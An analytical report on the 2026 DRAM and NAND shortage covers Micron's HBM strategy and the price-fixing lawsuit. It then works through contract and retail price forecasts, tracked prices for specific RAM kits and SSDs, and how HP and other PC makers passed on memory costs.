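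The evidence from 2026 is less clear. The unit's shipments fell again in the quarter to May, but by then Micron expected fewer PCs and phones to be sold. High memory prices were reducing some of the demand that Micron might otherwise have struggled to meet.

Micron denies that it is abandoning these markets. On a call with analysts in June, Micron (2026) said that it wanted its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market, and that it intended to keep supplying customers of every kind. Its units outside the data centre still brought in almost 40% of revenue. The share target limits how far Micron will pursue HBM sales, but the HBM market is growing rapidly, so Micron must still give it more wafers to keep the same share.

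### The price-fixing lawsuit

Another explanation for the shortage, alleged in the US class action against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, is that the three companies held back supply together. GamesRadar+ reported the case on 30 June 2026, and VGC still described the claim as an accusation in early October.

Micron has told investors that the shortage stems from slow factory construction, a lack of skilled workers, permits, energy supply, diminishing gains from new manufacturing processes and the growth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This explanation involves no wrongdoing, but Micron did not offer it in response to the lawsuit.

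Past cases offer some support to both sides. Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron had taken part but avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. Buyers later sued the same three companies over a price rise that began in 2016. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in 2022 because the companies' similar behaviour wasn't enough to suggest an agreement.

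The same distinction is central to the new case. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, but lets each respond to the same market in the same way. Messages about production plans or testimony from someone who attended a meeting would be the most direct evidence of an agreement. Without such evidence, the plaintiffs would need to show behaviour that makes little sense for a company acting alone, such as leaving working machines idle while customers offered record prices.

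Micron's published figures show no obvious sign that it is holding back supply. Its inventory was worth $8.6 billion in May 2026, close to the $8.4 billion of nine months earlier, so it doesn't seem to have been hoarding chips. It also raised its planned investment for the 2026 financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion and later to about $27 billion. These figures cover only one of the three main memory makers, and even slow expansion wouldn't show whether the companies were coordinating. A company with a large share of the market can decide by itself to build cautiously, because extra output lowers the price of everything else it sells.

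Profit margins explain the original move toward AI memory without any need for a conspiracy. These are Micron's gross margins for the unit that sells HBM and other memory to large cloud companies, and for the unit that supplies phones and PCs:

| Micron unit | Quarter to May 2025 | Quarter to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | 58% | 83% |
| Mobile and client | 24% | 87% |

In 2025, numbers like these would have given any memory maker a reason to sell more to data centres. By the spring of 2026, phone and PC memory had become at least as profitable by this measure, but Micron didn't move wafers back, and this measure doesn't explain why.

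Micron probably kept making HBM because of its contracts. By December 2025, it had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. It still had to deliver that HBM after conventional DRAM became much more expensive, with Micron's average DRAM price rising by more than 60% in the quarter to May alone. A wafer of HBM can also make as much money as a wafer of DDR5 at a lower gross margin, because it costs more to process and package.

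The 2027 figures should be a better test. Higher prices in Micron's 2027 HBM contracts have narrowed the margin gap between HBM and conventional DRAM, according to 鲍. If conventional DRAM still earned clearly more per wafer, a company acting alone would have good reason to make more of it and take sales from its rivals as its HBM commitments ran out. It would look suspicious if all three had the capacity to do so and none did.

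## How chip prices become RAM and SSD prices

On 30 September 2026, the day of Micron's call, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND from the third quarter to the fourth. Retail prices can move earlier or later than contract prices, or in the opposite direction.

### The forecast for PC memory

TrendForce expected DRAM price rises to slow and NAND price rises to speed up. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), published in July, had forecast third-quarter rises of 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. Data-centre SSDs explain the difference, because TrendForce expected demand for them, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026. They were also the only memory product whose price it expected to rise faster in the fourth quarter than in the third.

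TrendForce's published summary gave no separate percentages for PC DRAM or consumer SSDs, but it did describe each market, as 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports:

| Product | Main buyers | Contract price expected in Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PC DRAM | PC makers and module makers | Rising, because PC makers are still buying heavily |
| Client SSDs (finished drives for PCs) | PC makers | Rising modestly, because PC makers have stock left |
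| NAND wafers | Module makers | Rising slightly |
| Data-centre SSDs | Cloud companies and server makers | Rising faster than in Q3 |

Higher laptop prices were hurting sales, but PC makers still had a reason to keep buying DRAM, because TrendForce thought the supply of PC DRAM could shrink in 2027 as factories switched to server memory. For 2026, memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised PC makers and module makers. PC makers needed SSDs less urgently because they had stocked up in the first half of the year and only had to fill gaps, so sellers had to be more flexible on price.

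The wafer forecast is the most relevant one for someone buying an SSD in a shop, because many module makers make their drives from NAND bought as wafers. The 15–20% rise in the headlines mostly reflects what data centres pay. According to TrendForce, a module maker's costs would rise much less.

*RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) gives a price rise of 13–18% for PC DRAM in the fourth quarter. TrendForce had forecast the same range for conventional DRAM in the third quarter, so the figure may belong to that earlier period.

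TrendForce's quarterly forecasts can also miss by a lot. In October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% and warned that it might raise it again. Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

Sellers' opening offers can also be too high. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported in early July that memory makers were signalling rises of about 30% for the third quarter of 2026. At the end of that quarter, TrendForce still estimated the rise in conventional DRAM prices at 13–18%.

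### From the contract to the shelf

A 15% rise in chip prices can raise the shop price by less than 15%, even when it is passed on in full. Suppose the chips in a 32 GB kit cost a module maker $300, and the module maker and the shop each add $50, so the kit sells for $400. If the contract price rises 15%, the chips in the next batch cost $45 more per kit. If the module maker and the shop still add $50 each, the kit goes up to $445, an 11% rise.

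The extra $45 may also take time to reach the shopper, because the module maker and the shop still have kits built from $300 chips. If the module maker holds two months of stock and the shop holds one, and both base their prices on what they paid, the delay is about three months.

Sellers often don't price that way, because they need to replace what they sell. A module maker that sells a kit today has to spend $345 on chips for the next one, so it has good reason to raise its price immediately and make a larger profit on old stock. It can only do this if people will pay. If shoppers refuse to pay more than $400, the module maker can keep selling at $350 and make a gross profit of $5 per kit on the new batch instead of $50.

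TrendForce wrote in July 2026 that module makers couldn't pass on all of their higher NAND costs because USB drives and memory cards were selling poorly. Module makers responded by buying fewer wafers, so TrendForce expected wafer prices to rise much more slowly. Weak retail sales can thus hold down chip prices, although memory makers were limiting this effect by releasing fewer wafers for sale.

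Old stock also explains some of the discounts. In *Lexar regional manager says that RAM prices are expected to double*, Morales (2026) reports that a regional manager at Lexar, which sells RAM and SSDs, attributed stable prices and apparent bargains in June to distributors who were clearing old stock or buying from other regions. A distributor that bought kits cheaply in the spring can undercut competitors in the summer and still make money, but only until those kits run out.

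### Cheaper RAM during a record rise in contract prices

TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), published on 2 February, forecast that DRAM prices would rise faster than NAND prices in the first quarter of 2026. Conventional DRAM contract prices would rise by 90–95% and PC DRAM prices would at least double, while NAND prices would rise by 55–60%.

RAM in German shops got slightly cheaper in the same weeks. Tom's Hardware's *New report shows RAM prices are continuing to fall in Germany* reported that prices didn't rise in February and some fell, with one 32 GB Crucial kit down 20%. Notebookcheck also found DDR5 kits on Amazon's German site well below their January peaks and suggested that shoppers were no longer willing to pay the higher prices. PC Gamer's *Yes, some DDR5 RAM prices have dropped recently* reported that discounts had returned on some kits by the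 end of March. SSD prices didn't fall, and in the United States they were at a record high.

Weak demand is part of the explanation, but retail RAM prices had also risen too far ahead of contract prices to keep climbing as fast. On 27 September 2026, the median US price of DDR5 on the price tracker MemRadar was up 361% over a year but only 19% over six months (MemRadar, 2026). Those figures imply that DDR5 nearly quadrupled in price between September 2025 and March 2026, though this is approximate because the two comparisons use slightly different sets of kits.

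Contract prices rose more slowly than shop prices at first. They increased 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and were forecast to rise another 90–95% in the next, which would bring them to a little under three times their starting level. Contract prices kept rising after shop prices stalled. Micron's average DRAM price, for example, rose more than 60% in the quarter to May 2026.

Shops and module makers probably raised prices early because spot prices were rising sharply and they expected their next deliveries to cost far more. When those deliveries arrived, retail prices already covered much of the increase.

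Over a full year, chip prices and retail RAM prices rose by similar amounts. According to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 369% on a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. That makes the average price of DRAM about 4.5 times as high, and MemRadar's median DDR5 price was 4.6 times as high. The match is partly luck, since Counterpoint's average includes HBM and server memory. Still, it suggests that shops can't ignore chip prices for long, even when they appear to for a quarter or two.

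### A RAM kit and an SSD, month by month

Market-wide averages depend on which products a tracker includes, so the table below follows one RAM kit, the 32 GB Corsair Vengeance RGB (two 16 GB DDR5-6000 modules), and one SSD, the 2 TB Samsung 990 PRO. All but the last of the Corsair prices are monthly Amazon averages from MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History*. Most of the Samsung prices are for single days. The June and November prices come from articles on the games site Kotaku, and the rest come from MemRadar's *Samsung 990 PRO 2TB NVMe MZ-V9P2T0BW*.

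| Period | Corsair 32 GB DDR5 kit | Samsung 990 PRO 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $178 (median for the year) |
| December 2025 | $405 | – |
| January 2026 | $425 | – |
| March 2026 | $414 | – |
| June 2026 | $425 | about $370 (21 June) |
| August 2026 | $455 | – |
| September 2026 | $472 | $375 (14 September) |
| October 2026 | $580 | $414 (late October) |
| November 2026 | $600 | $390 (12 November) |
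| 5 December 2026 | $570 | – |

The Corsair record begins on 19 December 2025, after the price had already multiplied, and covers only a few days in most months before July. Günsch's German price tracker, *Speicherpreise im Check*, starts earlier and lists a similar Corsair kit at €126 in mid-September 2025 and €589 in mid-November 2026. Patriot's 32 GB Viper Venom kit rose from €87 to €509 over the same period.

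From December 2025 to June 2026, the American price of the Corsair kit rose by only 5%. It then climbed through the summer and jumped from $489 on 30 September to $549.95 the next day. The new contract quarter also began on 1 October, but a single listing isn't enough to tell whether that caused the jump.

By contrast, the SSD roughly doubled in price between 2025 and the summer of 2026, then stayed between about $370 and $415 except for one week. MemRadar recorded $1,299.99 on 22 September, almost 250% more than eight days earlier. Amazon had no offer of its own that day and the price came from another seller, so it is a poor measure of the SSD market.

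Other drives had their most expensive months earlier. WD's 1 TB SN850P peaked at $354.99 in January 2026 and cost $249.99 in mid-October, according to MemRadar's *1TB SN850P NVMe M.2 Officially Price Tracker*. Samsung's cheaper 2 TB drive, the 990 EVO Plus, cost $579.99 in early May and $369.99 in mid-October. It returned to $579.99 for one day, 31 August, according to MemRadar's *Samsung 990 EVO Plus 2TB NVMe Price Tracker*.

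The broader trackers all agree that RAM has risen far more than SSDs, even though their percentages differ:

| Tracker | Period | RAM | SSDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRadar, United States | Year to October 2026 | +323% (DDR5) | +144% (NVMe) |
| ComputerBase, Germany | Mid-September 2025 to mid-November 2026 | +446% | +162% |
| Digitec Galaxus, Switzerland | Year to October 2026 | about four times the price | more than double |

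The German figures come from Günsch's reporting for the hardware site ComputerBase, and *RAM kostet viermal so viel wie vor einem Jahr* (Reich, 2026) reports the Swiss retailer's figures. MemRadar's DDR5 figure covers 61 kits and comes from Malcolm's *MemRadar*, a description of the tracker on Product Hunt. MemRadar's SSD figure comes from its *Samsung 990 PRO w/ Heatsink 1TB PCIe NVMe*.

MemRadar's figure for the yearly increase in DDR5 prices fell from 361% in late September to 323% in October, even though RAM was getting more expensive. Prices had already begun to climb by October 2025, so the later comparison starts from a higher base, which likely explains the smaller increase.

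Large percentages are also easy to misread. *Noch kein Ende in Sicht* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) reports that DDR5 prices rose by up to 486% between July 2025 and August 2026, under a headline about a fivefold increase. A 486% rise would make a kit almost six times as expensive, so the two figures agree only if 486% is the new price as a percentage of the old one.

### Black Friday

RAM showed no sign of a sale eight days before Black Friday, which fell on 27 November 2026. The Viper Venom kit cost $487.99 on Amazon on 19 November, $2 less than on 10 November, according to BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026). BottleneckPC is a small site that earns commission on sales, but it had no obvious reason to play down discounts.

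Some real reductions followed. On 24 November, *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we’ve found* (Roach, 2026) listed savings of up to $110 on kits from Patriot, Team Group and V-Color. The same day, *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now* (Clark, 2026) treated any 32 GB kit under $500 as a deal worth listing.

On Black Friday, the cheapest 32 GB kit Jennings could find was the Viper Venom, at $419.99 from the American retailer Newegg (Jennings, 2026, *Patriot’s Viper Venom kit is the cheapest way to get 32GB*). That was 14% below Amazon's price eight days earlier, but still more than four times what a basic kit had cost in the summer of 2025. The lowest November price for the Corsair kit in the table was $552.93, 8% below its average for the month.

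Hale (2026) reported in *Corsair Vengeance RGB 32GB DDR5 memory kit is now £408* that a 32 GB Corsair Vengeance RGB kit cost £408 in Britain on Cyber Monday. It was among the cheapest kits with coloured lighting that TechRadar found during the sale.

SSD discounts can mislead when they are measured from an old peak price. *Samsung 990 PRO 2TB SSD Hits an All-Time Low* (Falak, 2026) presented the drive's price of $390 on 12 November as 39% off $640, but that peak had passed months before and $390 was an ordinary autumn price. The drive had also cost $390 on 1 September, according to TechRadar's *Samsung’s 'absolutely stellar' 2TB 990 Pro SSD is just $390*, and slightly less in June, when Kotaku's *Samsung Crashes the 990 Pro 2TB SSD by 42%* (2026) measured a similar discount from a peak of $639. Its actual all-time low on MemRadar is $149.43, from November 2023.

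RAM sellers may not have been able to cut prices much further. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit, the DRAM in a 32 GB kit would cost $486, more than the whole Viper Venom kit cost on Black Friday. Patriot and other module makers may pay less than that average, but a $420 kit probably either contained chips bought before the latest price rises or left its maker or retailer very little profit.

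Jakobi reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from about €8 in October 2025 to more than €44 in September 2026. At that price, the 16 chips in a 32 GB kit would cost over €700, yet finished kits in Germany start at about €490. The €44 therefore looks more like a spot price than what module makers pay for their regular supply.

### Whether the late-2026 rise has arrived

Retail RAM prices have risen more than TrendForce forecast for contract prices. The Corsair kit cost 29% more in October and November than its third-quarter average, while the forecast for contracts was a 10–15% rise. BottleneckPC's cheapest DDR5-6000 kit rose about 23%, from about $395 in September to about $485 on 10 November.

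Black Friday discounts then reversed some of the increase in the lowest prices. By 6 December, the cheapest 32 GB DDR5-6000 kits in the United States cost $430–440, according to Jakobi, who cites the Tom's Hardware tracker. That was 8–10% more than the $400 reported for the same type of kit in late August in Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*. The tracker lists the lowest US price for each kit, according to Tom's Hardware's *RAM price index 2026*, so one shop with old stock can keep the listed price down while most prices rise.

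Before tax, German prices were nearly the same as American ones. The €490 that Jakobi gives for the cheapest kits includes 19% VAT and would be about €412 without it. The American price, which excludes sales tax, converts to €400–410.

The rise also varied from kit to kit. Between mid-October and mid-November, Günsch's Corsair kit fell by €10 while a Kingston kit of the same size rose by €61. *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に* (佐藤, 2026) reports that an early November survey of shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, found only one pair of 16 GB DDR5 modules for less than ¥60,000. A pair of 64 GB modules cost ¥550,000, more than twice as much per gigabyte.

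Chip prices were also still rising. A basic PC memory chip reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Final contract figures for the quarter weren't yet available in early December, but on 18 November TrendForce was still forecasting a 10–15% rise.

SSD prices had risen less. Günsch's average for German SSDs went from 146% above its starting point in mid-October to 162% above it in mid-November, an increase of about 6.5% in a month. The Samsung 990 PRO cost no more in mid-November than at the start of September. This is closer to the slight rise in wafer prices that TrendForce expected than to the 15–20% for NAND as a whole. On 24 November, Amir (2026) reported in *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* that NAND prices might soon come down, though DRAM prices were holding.

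### The prediction that RAM would double

Morales reported on 6 June that the Lexar manager who explained the summer discounts also expected RAM prices to double by the end of 2026. At about that time, the cheapest 32 GB of DDR5 in the United States cost $374.97, according to the Tom's Hardware article *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum*.

A doubling would have taken the price of the cheapest kits from $375 to $750. Six months later they cost $430–440, an increase of 15–17%. The Corsair kit rose more, by 34%, from an average of $425 in June to $570 on 5 December. MemRadar recorded it at $749 on one day in early December, still less than double its June average. With less than four weeks of the year left, the prediction was almost certainly going to fail.

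For that to happen, chip prices would have had to rise much more sharply than anyone was forecasting. TrendForce's forecast ranges for the third and fourth quarters compound to a total increase of 24–36%. If memory makers had obtained the 30% increase they were asking for in the third quarter, followed by 15% in the fourth, contract prices would have risen by about half.

Lexar's manager had an interest in predicting higher prices, because Lexar benefits when shops and distributors order early. But prices did rise, and anyone who took the June discounts as the start of a decline and waited would have paid more in October.

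### What TrendForce's path for 2027 adds up to

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would keep rising in 2027, but by less each quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

The table sets the price in the third quarter of 2026 at 100 and compounds the rises at the bottom and top of each range:

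| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price if every rise is at the bottom | Price if every rise is at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 110 | 115 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 116 | 127 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 119 | 137 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 119 | 143 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 119 | 151 |

By the end of 2027, contract prices would be 19–51% higher than in the third quarter of 2026, with a rise of 8–31% during 2027 itself. Prices would reach either extreme only if every quarter came in at the same end of its range. The midpoints of the quarterly ranges give a total rise of about 34%.

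If retail prices followed TrendForce's forecast exactly, a kit that cost $435 in December 2026 would cost between $470 and $570 a year later. They rarely do, and as the earlier example shows, the percentage rise may be smaller even if sellers pass on the full increase in chip costs. The calculation is still a useful guide to scale. TrendForce's forecast shows nothing like the year to September 2026, when the retail price of DDR5 more than quadrupled.

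Counterpoint's forecast was a little better for buyers, with smaller increases up to the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year. The two firms differ mostly over when prices will stop rising. In TrendForce's forecast, prices are flat from July at the low end of the range and rise until December at the high end. If prices rose as TrendForce forecast until March and then stopped, they would settle at a record high, 16–27% above their level in the third quarter of 2026.

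TrendForce soon became slightly less certain about the end of 2027. *Speicherkrise* (Schräer, 2026) reports that on 1 December it still expected price rises to keep shrinking during 2027, with prices levelling off in the second half and falling from early 2028. But it added a second scenario in which server demand weakens, server makers use up their memory stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. A 5% fall in that quarter, for example, would reduce the lowest figure for the year from 8% to about 3%.

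Shoppers would probably have to wait for lower prices, since Schräer and Jakobi both say that cuts in contract prices take time to reach shops. Jakobi puts the delay at several months. Sellers that bought kits at high prices will try to avoid selling them at a loss. But shops can cut prices sooner when customers stop buying, as the fall in German RAM prices in early 2026 shows.

### How a worse shortage can bring smaller rises

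Micron and Samsung expect the shortage to be worse in 2027, while TrendForce and Counterpoint expect prices to rise more slowly. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because after a year in which prices more than quadrupled, even a small percentage increase can add a lot of money. For example, a $10 increase is 10% of a $100 price but only 2.5% of a $400 price.

High prices also reduce how much people buy. TrendForce wrote in July that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. Once those buyers start cutting orders, sellers gain less by raising prices, even if their factories are at full capacity. Cloud companies can still outbid PC and phone makers, which leaves less memory for PCs without necessarily making each gigabyte much more expensive.

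The price ceilings in long-term contracts also hold down the average, so TrendForce expected some makers' server memory prices to lag behind the market in the fourth quarter.

The slowdown is also limited to conventional DRAM. When TrendForce includes HBM, the memory used in AI processors, its forecast price increase grows from 8–13% in the third quarter to 15–20% in the fourth, according to figures in Evertiq. HBM was becoming more expensive, or making up a larger share of sales, while price rises for other DRAM were slowing.

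These explanations account for much of the disagreement between the forecasters, but they also differ on demand. In December TrendForce listed several risks to data centre construction, including limited electricity, new restrictions on exports of AI chips to China and uncertainty over US policy. It also noted that Chinese cloud companies had already cut some of their orders for server memory, although North American companies had taken most of the supply this freed. If demand grows as strongly as Micron expects, module makers without a price ceiling could face much larger rises in the second half of 2027 than the 0–5% a quarter that TrendForce forecasts.

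## What PC makers do when memory costs more

At HP, the world's second-largest PC maker, memory rose from 15% to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in a year (Ehsan, 2026, *HP Earnings*). PC makers responded in 2026 by raising prices, accepting smaller profits, fitting less memory, dropping their cheapest models, and buying memory early to hold in stock.

### The cost of a laptop's parts

The percentage rise in a PC's parts cost equals the share spent on memory and storage multiplied by the percentage rise in their price. For example, at HP's 40% share, a mid-range laptop with $600 of parts would contain $240 of memory and storage. A 15% rise in their price would add $36, or 6% of the parts cost (0.40 × 0.15).

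The 15% increase is the top of TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2026. It is probably too high for the laptop's SSD, since TrendForce expected PC makers to pay only modestly more for SSDs.

If the maker of a $900 laptop adds only the $36 in extra cost to the price, the shopper pays 4% more. If the maker and the shop keep their usual percentage margins, the shopper pays the full 6% more, or $54.

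HP's two percentages also give a rough idea of how much more it was paying for memory. If $100 of parts included $15 of memory, and the other $85 of parts cost the same a year later but made up only 60% of the total, the total would be about $142 and the memory about $57. HP would then be paying 3.8 times as much for the memory in each PC and 42% more for all the parts together. This assumes that HP kept selling the same kinds of PC with the same amount of memory, which it may not have done. The estimated increase is roughly in line with that in Counterpoint's average DRAM price, which rose about 4.5-fold over a similar period.

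Now that memory is a larger share of the parts cost, each further increase in its price raises the total by more. A 15% rise in memory prices adds 6% to the total when memory's share is 40%, whereas it took a 40% rise to add that much when the share was 15%. Slower increases in memory prices therefore help PC makers less than the percentages suggest.

Cheap laptops suffer most. A basic Windows laptop needs a certain amount of memory and storage to be usable, and an expensive one may have only twice as much, because much of the extra money goes on a better screen, processor and case. In this table only the 40% share comes from HP, and the other figures are illustrations:

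| | Cheap laptop | Mid-range laptop | Expensive laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of all parts | $300 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Memory and storage | $150 | $240 | $360 |
| Share of parts cost | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Extra cost if memory and storage rise 15% | $22.50 | $36 | $54 |
| Rise in parts cost | 7.5% | 6% | 4.5% |

When memory prices rise, an expensive laptop's cost goes up by more dollars than a cheap one's, but by a smaller percentage. The research firm Omdia estimated in early 2026 that typical memory and storage for a PC cost $90 to $165 more than in the first quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *PC Shipments Forecast to Decline 12 Percent in 2026*. An extra $90 is 22.5% of the price of a $400 laptop, while an extra $165 is only 11% of the price of a $1,500 one. Memory has become much more expensive since then, with average prices rising 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second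 quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

### Higher prices and smaller profits

HP passed on most of its extra costs. In the quarter to 31 October 2026, its PC division shipped 29% fewer units than a year earlier, but its PC revenue rose 14% to $11.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). That works out to about 61% more revenue per PC. In the previous quarter, PC revenue rose 18% on fewer units, according to Nordqvist's *HP raises outlook as PC revenue climbs 18% despite lower unit volume* (2026).

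A customer who bought the same HP model in both years would probably have seen a smaller rise than that 61%, because the mix of PCs HP sold also changed. Its revenue from businesses grew 23% while its revenue from consumers fell 7%, and business PCs tend to be more expensive. Nearly 60% of the PCs it shipped were "AI PCs", which have a processor designed to run AI models on the machine itself and also tend to cost more.

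HP's PC division brought in about $1.4 billion more revenue than a year earlier but made less profit. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after production and running costs, fell from 5.8% to 3.0% as memory and storage became more expensive, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). Together with the revenue figures, those margins imply that operating profit fell from about $600 million to $350 million.

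PC makers brought in more revenue but not necessarily more profit, so the title of TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) is easy to misread. IDC analysts Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) wrote in July that makers were raising prices faster than demand was falling. But HP's autumn results show that a PC maker may keep little of that revenue.

In August, HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, warned investors that she expected memory and storage to take up an even larger share of parts costs and squeeze margins, especially on PCs (Alspach, 2026, *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*). She also expected costs to rise more slowly in the financial year that began in November 2026. On their November call, HP's executives said memory costs were still rising (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

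At a 3% margin, HP makes $27 on a $900 laptop, which would not cover the $36 of extra cost in the example above. HP would have to pass on at least $9 of the $36 to avoid a loss, and probably most of it.

Apple had also raised prices by late June 2026, according to *Memory shortage drives long-term uptrend as Apple hikes prices* (Liu, 2026). *Micron RAM Shortage 2028* (Quintet, 2026) reports that by August, a Mac mini with every upgrade cost more than 10,000 Canadian dollars. The Mac mini is normally Apple's cheapest desktop, but a fully upgraded one has far more memory and storage than the basic model. The shortage usually affects expensive machines less, but this one is an exception because chips make up so much of its price. Apple already charged a lot for these upgrades before the shortage, so not all of the price is due to it.

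### Less memory for the same money

A PC maker can also keep the price down by installing less memory. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average price, fitting 8 GB of DRAM instead of 16 GB would save about $122. That is a fifth of the parts cost in the $600 example and more than three times the $36 increase.

Some PC brands were fitting smaller SSDs to mainstream models and considering the older GDDR6 to save money on graphics memory, according to 蘇. Analysts had warned business customers as early as January to expect PCs with less memory at higher prices, Swain writes. IDC also expected makers to use lower-spec configurations to keep devices affordable, according to ITdaily's *IDC expects sharp decline in PC sales*.

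Tom's Hardware's *IDC expects average PC prices to jump by up to 8%* reports that a few sellers were offering ready-built desktops without any RAM. This lowers the advertised price, but it saves buyers money only if they already own compatible memory.

Smaller specifications also distort the price statistics. If a laptop still costs $700 but comes with half the storage, IDC's average price doesn't change. Comparing a 2026 laptop with an older one therefore means checking the RAM and SSD as well as the price.

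### Fewer cheap laptops

When memory makes up half the parts cost of a cheap laptop, the maker may be unable to sell one at a price its customers will pay. It can earn more by using the same chips in a more expensive model. TechSpot reports that IDC describes makers as "decapitating" the low end of the PC and phone markets to protect their margins. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) also reports that memory costs are pushing affordable PCs out of the market.

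The expected drop in low-priced devices is clearest in phones, because IDC counts phone sales by price. IDC forecasts that companies will ship about 180 million phones costing less than $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

When cheap models disappear, the average price rises even if every other price stays the same. If a shop sells five laptops at $400 and five at $1,000, the average price is $700. If it can no longer get two of the $400 laptops, the average for the remaining eight is $775, almost 11% higher. People shopping for a $1,000 laptop would be unaffected, but some with only $400 to spend might not be able to buy a laptop there.

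Apple's low-cost laptop, the MacBook Neo, sold better than expected and pressured makers of Windows PCs to hold some prices down, according to IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026). IDC thought this was keeping some cheap laptops on the market, though it still expected average prices to rise.

Some laptops with 16 GB of RAM were still on sale for less than $500 in December 2026, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). At Counterpoint's average price, the DRAM alone would cost about $243. A maker could hardly profitably build such a laptop from newly bought chips, so these offers probably depend on older stock or cheaper contracts. IDC advised people who need a new laptop to buy during the holidays, which it thought might be the last chance to get a mainstream model at a budget price.

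### Buying early

PC makers and shops stocked up in the first half of 2026 before prices rose, which made the market look healthier than it was. Worldwide shipments grew 3% in the first quarter and fell only 3.8% in the second. They then dropped 20.1% in the third, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026).

These figures count PCs that makers send to shops and distributors, as well as those they sell directly. If HP delivered a laptop to a retailer in May and a customer bought it in September, it counts in the second quarter. Shipments usually rise from the second quarter to the third, but in 2026 they fell by 9.1% because shops were still selling the stock they already had.

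Early buying delays the price increase for shoppers and may bring discounts. Jitesh Ubrani of IDC said in October that sellers were worried about holding too many PCs while high prices were putting customers off, which could lead to promotions. But Ubrani didn't expect "pricing anywhere near what it was a year ago". TrendForce said the cheaper stock was already running down, and laptops made with expensive parts were replacing it during the fourth quarter.

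PC makers kept buying DRAM heavily even as they sold fewer PCs, because TrendForce expects tight supply in 2027. Buying ahead makes sense if TrendForce is roughly right about prices. At the midpoints of its forecasts, contract prices at the end of 2027 would be about 34% higher than in the third quarter of 2026, so a maker that bought at the earlier price would pay about a quarter less than one that waited. Even if prices followed the bottom of TrendForce's ranges and then fell 5% in the last quarter of 2027, the early buyer would still pay less, before storage and financing costs. The risk is that customers stop buying PCs and the maker has more memory than it can use.

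Large companies have the cash for this strategy, but it hasn't protected their sales. The three biggest PC makers, which IDC lists as Lenovo, HP and Dell, shipped 11.6 million fewer units in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. IDC's figures imply that total market shipments fell by just under 16 million, so these three would account for nearly three-quarters of the decline.

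### IDC's forecasts for 2026

IDC has repeatedly had to make its forecasts for the year gloomier:

| Date of forecast | PC shipments in 2026 | Average PC price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −2.4% | – |
| Late 2025, worst case | −8.9% | up to +8% in 2026 |
| March 2026 | −11.3% | – |
| June 2026 | −11.3% | +17% in 2026 |
| December 2026 | −13.9% | +34.8% in the fourth quarter |

The largest change to the shipment forecast came on 12 March, when IDC predicted an 11.3% fall in PC shipments for 2026 and blamed memory shortages, rising component prices and wider supply problems (Ubrani and Reith, 2026, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*). Omdia forecast a similar fall of 12%. Alongside the same shipment forecast, IDC has also put the year's price rise at 18.3%.

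The December price figure is the rise from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. June's 17% covers the whole year, including months when shops still had plenty of cheaper PCs, so the two aren't directly comparable. With each quarter weighted equally, the year could still end at 17% if the first three quarters averaged a rise of about 11%. The December figure is also partly a forecast, since IDC published it on 2 December.

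Prices have risen much faster in some places. Brecher's *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* reports that the average Windows laptop in North America cost 60.5% more in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. This average, like the others, reflects both higher prices for the same laptops and the loss of cheap ones.

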